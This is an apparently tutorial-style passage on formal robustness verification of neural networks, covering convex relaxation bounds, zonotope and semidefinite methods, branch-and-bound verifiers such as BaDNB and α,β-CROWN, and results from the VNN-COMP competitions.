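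The supergradient solver was consistently closer to the optimum than the 2018 dual, although both used Adam with the same settings. The proximal solver was better still on average, but its results varied more. Putting the 2018 dual's final μ into the new formula improved most of the bounds, as the theorem predicts, but optimizing ρ directly was better in the vast majority of cases. On a network with ordinary training, tested at 5/255, the advantage was larger, and the 2018 dual still gave loose bounds for some images after 1,040 steps.

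De Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment with three time budgets and CROWN as the starting point. A few iterations removed the worst of CROWN's bounds, and larger budgets improved the average considerably. But the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, and Gurobi took much longer still. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without saving much time. The hardware was not matched, since Gurobi ran on four processor cores and the other methods ran on a graphics processor. Bunel and colleagues attribute much of their methods' advantage to the ability to use such hardware.

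### The convex relaxation barrier

A faster solver reaches the Planet bound sooner but cannot exceed it. In the toy network, tighter intermediate bounds wouldn't help either, because the bounds on p and q are already exact.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many methods share this limit. Their analysis covers every method that replaces each activation layer separately with a convex region, including Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN. The tightest such region for a ReLU is Ehlers's triangle. Dvijotham and colleagues had shown that the 2018 dual has the same optimum as the tightest such relaxation for ReLUs, and Salman, Yang and colleagues proved the same for sigmoids, tanh and several other activations. The decomposition also has this optimum on ReLU networks, so the limit applies to it too.

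Salman and colleagues measured the barrier by solving the linear programs exactly, including two for every hidden neuron to get the tightest intermediate bounds. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks.

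| Training and test radius | Error under attack | Verified error, exact solver | Verified error, best Planet bound | Verified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the best Planet bound closes only about a quarter of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the exact solver's result. This gap is small on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Salman and colleagues therefore note that the barrier does not necessarily prevent certified training from working. It matters most for networks not trained to be easy to verify.

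They trace part of the looseness to the intermediate bounds, which limit each neuron separately and so form a box. In the toy network, the box allows p = q = 2, which no input can produce. To pass the barrier, a method has to keep some information about which values the neurons can take together.

### Tighter relaxations of one neuron

One option is to keep the triangle's focus on a single neuron but relate its output to all of its inputs. The triangle relates r only to the sum p = x1 + x2. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the smallest convex region that contains r together with x1 and x2, when each input has its own limits. For the toy network, this region adds

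r ≤ 1 + x1 and r ≤ 1 + x2,

and for the second neuron s ≤ 1 + x1 and s ≤ 1 − x2. Adding r ≤ 1 + x2 and s ≤ 1 − x2 gives r + s ≤ 2, so y ≥ 0.5. This is the true minimum, and it proves the specification.

The difficulty is that the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron. However, given a point outside the region, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. A solver can therefore start with a few inequalities and add others as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the advantage over the triangle at a single neuron can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Their fast propagation algorithm verified more cases than the best possible method based on triangles.

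Ross Anderson and others had earlier found an equivalent description with one extra variable per neuron. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (2021), De Palma, Behl, Bunel, Torr and Kumar built a dual solver for this relaxation. The solver works with a small set of inequalities, the active set, and adds to it during the search. Its bounds can exceed the Planet optimum, but each takes longer to compute than a bound from Lagrangian decomposition.

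### Zonotopes inside the decomposition

A second option is to keep track of how the neurons in a layer vary together. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, replace the box of intermediate bounds in the decomposition with a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points we get by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. In the toy network,

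(p, q) = x1·(1, 1) + x2·(1, −1),

so the zonotope is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). It excludes the impossible point (2, 2). The largest value of r + s on the diamond is 2, so the decomposition gives y ≥ 0.5 even with ρ = (0, 0).

The drawback is that the neurons in a group can no longer be handled separately. Minimizing over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. Jordan and colleagues therefore split each layer into pairs of neurons. For a pair, the zonotope is a polygon, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. After the search, the method merges neurons in the last layer or two into groups of up to 20 and bounds each group with a mixed-integer solver. The table gives average times in seconds on an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, first for bounding only the output and then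 for bounding every neuron in turn.

| Method | Output only | Every neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| Planet linear program | 4.8 | 2,132.2 |
| Active sets | 16.9 | 138.9 (256 steps), 289.3 (512 steps) |
| Zonotopes with mixed-integer step | 23.1 | 51.7 |

Jordan and colleagues say their method is both faster and tighter than linear programming. The reported times support the claim about speed only when the method bounds every neuron. In that setting, the zonotope bounds were also comparable to or better than those from 512 steps with active sets, and took less than a fifth of the time. On a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.12, the zonotope method proved 52.6% of the images robust, compared with 16.6% for the decomposition. On a fully connected network with eight layers of 200 neurons, at radius 0.015, the share rose only from 27.4% to 29.7%.

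### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite programming, which also keeps track of pairs of neurons, describes a ReLU by r ≥ 0, r ≥ p and r(r − p) = 0. One way to understand the relaxation is that it allows the network's values to be random and requires the last equation to hold only on average. In the toy network, avg(r²) = avg(rp) implies

avg(r) ≤ avg(p)/2 + √avg(p²)/2,

and the same holds for s and q. The averages of p² and q² add up to at most 4, so the two square roots add up to at most 2√2. Since (p + q)/2 = x1 ≤ 1, the average of r + s is at most 1 + √2, and y ≥ 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.09. This proves the specification, though it falls short of the true minimum of 0.5.

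DeepMind researchers, including Dvijotham and Bunel, worked with Raghunathan, Steinhardt, Liang and others to make semidefinite bounds practical. Their 2020 paper, with Sumanth Dathathri as first author, presents a memory-efficient semidefinite method for "verification-agnostic" networks, which are trained without regard to any verifier. Bounds that take less computation tend to be loose on these networks. However, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best semidefinite solvers, with hardware acceleration, require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

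SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming only to derive a better formula for bound propagation. It handles perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the allowed inputs form a ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses this ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds and recomputes their constant terms for the ball. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs about n² for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the new constant can be up to √n times tighter.

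Suppose the toy network's inputs lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. Then (p, q) lies in a disc of radius √2. Bound propagation encloses this disc in a square and gives r + s ≤ x1 + √2, so y ≥ 0.09. The new formula gives r + s ≤ x1 + 1, so y ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified that 63.5% of 200 test images were correctly classified and robust, taking 73 seconds per image. An attack showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. α-CROWN, the propagation method that SDP-CROWN builds on, verified 2.5%, and its best variant with branching or extra inequalities verified 6%.

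Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks so that the output changes slowly with the input. This helps explain why a much cruder method, which multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each layer, proved 47.5% of images robust in about a second. On their smallest MNIST network, a full semidefinite program proved 53% of images robust in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. SDP-CROWN's improvement is also specific to Euclidean limits. When every pixel has its own limit, the set of allowed inputs is already a box, so enclosing it in a box loses nothing.

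## Exact verification by branch and bound

When a lower bound leaves a specification undecided, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as "the first ReLU returns its input unchanged" and "the first ReLU returns zero", and bounds each case separately. Each case allows fewer values than the whole problem, so its best bound is at least as high.

### What complete verifiers have in common

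*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* showed that most complete verifiers of the time were forms of branch and bound. These verifiers keep a list of open cases. If the lower bound for a case is at least 0, the verifier discards it. It also runs the network on an input taken from the bound calculation. If the margin at that input is negative, the specification is false and the search stops. Otherwise the verifier splits the case and continues. Once a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear and the Planet relaxation is exact, so the search must end, though it may take 2^N cases.

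The verifiers differ in how they split and how they bound. Reluplex and Planet split on ReLUs and use linear programming to rule out cases. A mixed-integer solver splits in much the same way by fixing one of its 0-or-1 variables, and it bounds each case by letting the rest take fractional values. ReluVal splits the range of an input, while its successor Neurify splits on ReLUs. According to De Palma and colleagues, splitting inputs works poorly on large convolutional networks.

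Any incomplete verifier can supply the bounds, so a faster one can make the complete verifier faster. Tighter bounds discard more cases but take longer to compute, so the verifier gets through fewer cases per second. Bunel and colleagues designed the decomposition with this tradeoff in mind, since a user can stop an anytime solver at the point that best balances tightness and speed.

### The toy network in three cases

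The Planet bound for the toy network is −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The table shows the effect of each split. The middle column shows the result of replacing every ReLU that is still ambiguous with the upper edge of its triangle.

| Case | Lower bound on y in terms of the inputs | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| First ReLU blocks | 1.5 − x1/2 + x2/2 | 0.5 |
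| First ReLU passes | 1.5 − 3·x1/2 − x2/2 | −0.5 |
| First passes, second blocks | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| Both pass | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The first split proves the blocking case but not the passing case. Splitting the passing case on the second ReLU proves both of the resulting cases. The search ends with three cases instead of four because the blocking case needed no further split.

If the constant is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the specification is false, and the search can show this before any split. The bound calculation has its minimum at x1 = 1, and running the network there gives a margin of −0.5. The attack described earlier, which started on a flat region, did not find this input.

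### How BaDNB works

De Palma and colleagues built their verifier, BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), by changing most parts of BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and others. BaBSR uses Gurobi to solve the Planet linear program for every case, while BaDNB uses the proximal solver for Lagrangian decomposition.

BaDNB takes between 100 and 1,600 open cases at a time, choosing those with the lowest bounds. It splits them all and bounds the resulting cases together on one GPU.

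Each new case inherits its starting multipliers from the case it came from. In the toy network these are ρ = (1/2, 1/2). In the blocking case, r is 0 and pᴮ lies between −2 and 0. The old multipliers still give a bound of −0.5, with pᴮ = −2. If we break the ties by choosing x = (1, −1) and, for the second neuron, the corner (2, 2), then pᴬ = 0 and the copies of q agree. One supergradient step of size 1/4 then moves ρ to (0, 1/2), which raises the bound to 0.5 and proves the case.

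**Filtered Smart Branching.** A network with thousands of ReLUs has too many possible splits for a verifier to bound both cases of each and keep the best, so BaDNB first scores all ambiguous ReLUs with one backward pass. One score estimates how much a split would change Wong and Kolter's bound, ignoring the split's effect on earlier layers. The other is the neuron's multiplier times the largest gap between the triangle's upper edge and the ReLU. In the toy network the gap and the multiplier are both 1 for each neuron, so the two neurons tie.

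The best neuron in each layer under each score becomes a candidate. BaDNB then uses CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter to compute fast bounds for both cases of every candidate. It picks the candidate whose worse case has the highest bound, so a split that nearly solves one case but leaves the other unchanged ranks low.

**Intermediate bounds.** A split can tighten the bounds on every neuron in later layers. BaBSR recomputes these bounds after each split, which can take thousands of calculations per case. BaDNB computes them only once, before the first split. For each layer, it uses either CROWN or Wong and Kolter's method, whichever gives better bounds.

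**Solver effort.** Early splits tend to improve the bound a lot and later ones less. BaDNB starts with few solver steps per case and keeps a running average of the improvement from splitting. It switches to more steps when

(bound gained from the extra steps) × (old time ÷ new time) > (average bound gained from a split).

### Results on OVAL and COLT

The OVAL problems use three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Each network has 100 specifications, each concerning one wrong label. Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar, who made the set, chose the perturbation radii by binary search so that the problems would be neither trivial nor too hard for BaBSR to solve. The COLT problems use two larger networks and require robustness against every wrong label, with 82 specifications at radius 2/255 and 56 at 8/255.

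The table gives average times in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets. The time limit was one hour, and each timeout counts as one hour in the average.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | COLT 2/255 | COLT 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of ReLUs | 3,172 | 6,244 | 6,756 | 16,643 | 49,411 |
| BaDNB | 309.3 (7%) | 165.5 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) | 211.1 (5%) | 667.3 (14%) |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352.2 (25%) | 1,236.5 (17%) | 782.8 (7%) | 1,313.9 (26%) | 1,461.5 (36%) |
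| Mixed-integer solver | 2,582.3 (57%) | 1,702.9 (38%) | 1,831.4 (25%) | 1,353.1 (26%) | 1,611.5 (38%) |
| ERAN | 805.9 (5%) | 632.1 (9%) | 545.7 (0%) | 1,136.8 (28%) | 1,542.0 (41%) |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 1,081.0 (29%) | 1,431.5 (39%) |
| VeriNet | – | – | – | 845.6 (23%) | 1,225.2 (34%) |

On the Deep network, BaDNB was about 75 times as fast as the Gurobi version and 52 times as fast as ERAN, a toolbox that combines bound propagation with linear and mixed-integer programming. But on the Base network, ERAN timed out slightly less often than BaDNB.

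BaDNB ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU, while Gurobi used six processor cores and ERAN used 14 for OVAL and 10 for COLT. The COLT figures for ERAN, nnenum and VeriNet come from a 2020 competition with a five-minute limit. De Palma and colleagues count every problem those tools left unsolved as a full hour, even one they could have solved in six minutes, which puts them at a disadvantage in the COLT comparison. This doesn't affect the comparison with BaBSR and the mixed-integer solver.

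### Where the speed came from

De Palma and colleagues also changed one part at a time. Their OVAL experiments, placed in order, give a rough breakdown in average seconds. Some settings varied slightly between experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352.2 | 1,236.5 | 782.8 |
| 2018 dual on a GPU instead of Gurobi | 812.8 | 638.6 | 257.0 |
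| Proximal solver instead of the 2018 dual | 808.6 | 498.7 | 206.5 |
| Filtered Smart Branching added | 546.2 | 247.1 | 32.3 |
| Intermediate bounds from CROWN, computed once | 329.5 | 230.3 | 11.4 |
| Adjustable solver effort added (BaDNB) | 309.3 | 165.5 | 10.5 |

The 2018 dual accounted for most of the improvement over Gurobi. Compared with that dual, the newer decomposition took almost the same time on the Base network and about a fifth less on the other two. In these tests, computing bounds quickly mattered more than making them tight. On the Deep network, Gurobi took almost four times as long as the proximal solver, even though it averaged only 848 cases per problem and the proximal solver averaged 18,140.

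Better branching brought the largest gain on the Deep network, a factor of more than six. It also beat a graph neural network that Lu and Kumar had trained to choose splits, which averaged 88.4 seconds on that network. When De Palma and colleagues used the new scores without the final round of fast bounds, verifying the Deep network took longer than with BaBSR's original rule, because the scores favoured early layers and each split there forced more intermediate bounds to be recomputed.

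Computing intermediate bounds only once, instead of updating them after every split, made them looser. On the Base network, this raised the number of cases from 56,824 to 97,219, but the average time fell from 384.6 to 329.5 seconds.

### Beta-CROWN

Bounds that were quick to compute could also be too loose. When De Palma and colleagues bounded each case using only CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, the verifier timed out on 66% of the Base problems, 84% of the Wide ones and 53% of the Deep ones. It handled far more cases than it did with the dual solvers, but the bounds improved too little after each split.

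Part of the reason is that plain bound propagation makes poor use of a split. It replaces the chosen ReLU with the correct straight line but ignores the condition that defines the case. Suppose the toy margin were 2.5 + r − s, and consider the case where the first ReLU passes. Then r = p, and propagation gives

y ≥ 2.5 + p − (q/2 + 1) = 1.5 + x1/2 + 3·x2/2 ≥ −0.5.

The minimum is at x = (−1, −1), where p = −2. But this input doesn't belong to the case, which requires p ≥ 0.

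Beta-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and others published in 2021, adds the missing condition with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Since p is at least 0 throughout the case, subtracting β·p can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid bound:

y ≥ 1.5 + x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − β(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 1.5 − x1/2 + x2/2, whose minimum is 0.5. The verifier improves β by gradient steps and, like the DeepMind duals, can be stopped at any step and still give a valid bound.

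In the decomposition, the split restricts pᴮ to the range from 0 to 2, and the solver adjusts ρ₁ to exploit this. Bound propagation corresponds to ρ₁ = −1 in this example, and Beta-CROWN's bound is the decomposition's bound with ρ₁ = β − 1. Beta-CROWN thus gets the benefit of a dual search while keeping CROWN's simple backward pass.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with α-CROWN, which uses gradient steps to improve the intermediate and final bounds. Like BaDNB, it bounds many cases on a GPU and improves multipliers step by step, but it uses bound propagation instead of Lagrangian decomposition. Later versions add inequalities that cut away impossible values and support branching on activations other than ReLUs. For small networks, it can still call a mixed-integer solver.

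### Clip-and-Verify

BaDNB leaves intermediate bounds unchanged after the first split. Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition, instead removes parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and tightens the intermediate bounds for the rest. The α,β-CROWN team describes the method in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

The original toy network shows why this can help. Before any split, we know that y ≥ 0.5 − x1, so any violating input must have x1 > 0.5. On that part of the box, p and q lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper edges of the triangles drop to r ≤ 0.8p + 0.4 and s ≤ 0.8q + 0.4, so

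y ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(p + q) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1.

No violation is possible there either, which proves the specification without any splits. The team reports that Clip-and-Verify more than halved problem size and total running time on a set of neural controller stability problems.

### The verification competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and each tool's developers choose its settings before the final test problems become public. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. The time limits for a benchmark's problems can total at most six hours, which favours fast methods over those that need days.

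In 2025, α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NeuralSAT combines bounds with the conflict learning of SMT solvers, as Planet also does. The benchmark networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier, but some of its specifications allowed only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

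Thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, where it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Like the winner, it improves ReLU relaxations in the style of α-CROWN and runs branch and bound on a GPU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* concludes that combining GPU bound propagation with branch and bound remains the most successful approach.

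The ACAS Xu problems, which originally took from seconds to days to verify, are now routine. Three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. The 60 problems on networks from certified training were harder. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 544 specifications in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though SuperSimple ran without a GPU. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the certified-training benchmark, it proved none. It also proved none on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the problems that CROWN could solve alone.

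The scores depend on the tools being sound, which is difficult to check. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organizers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN.

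In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input limits when checking counterexamples, because under the old rule one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. They have no comparable test for claimed proofs, and they name machine-produced proofs as a long-term requirement for future competitions.
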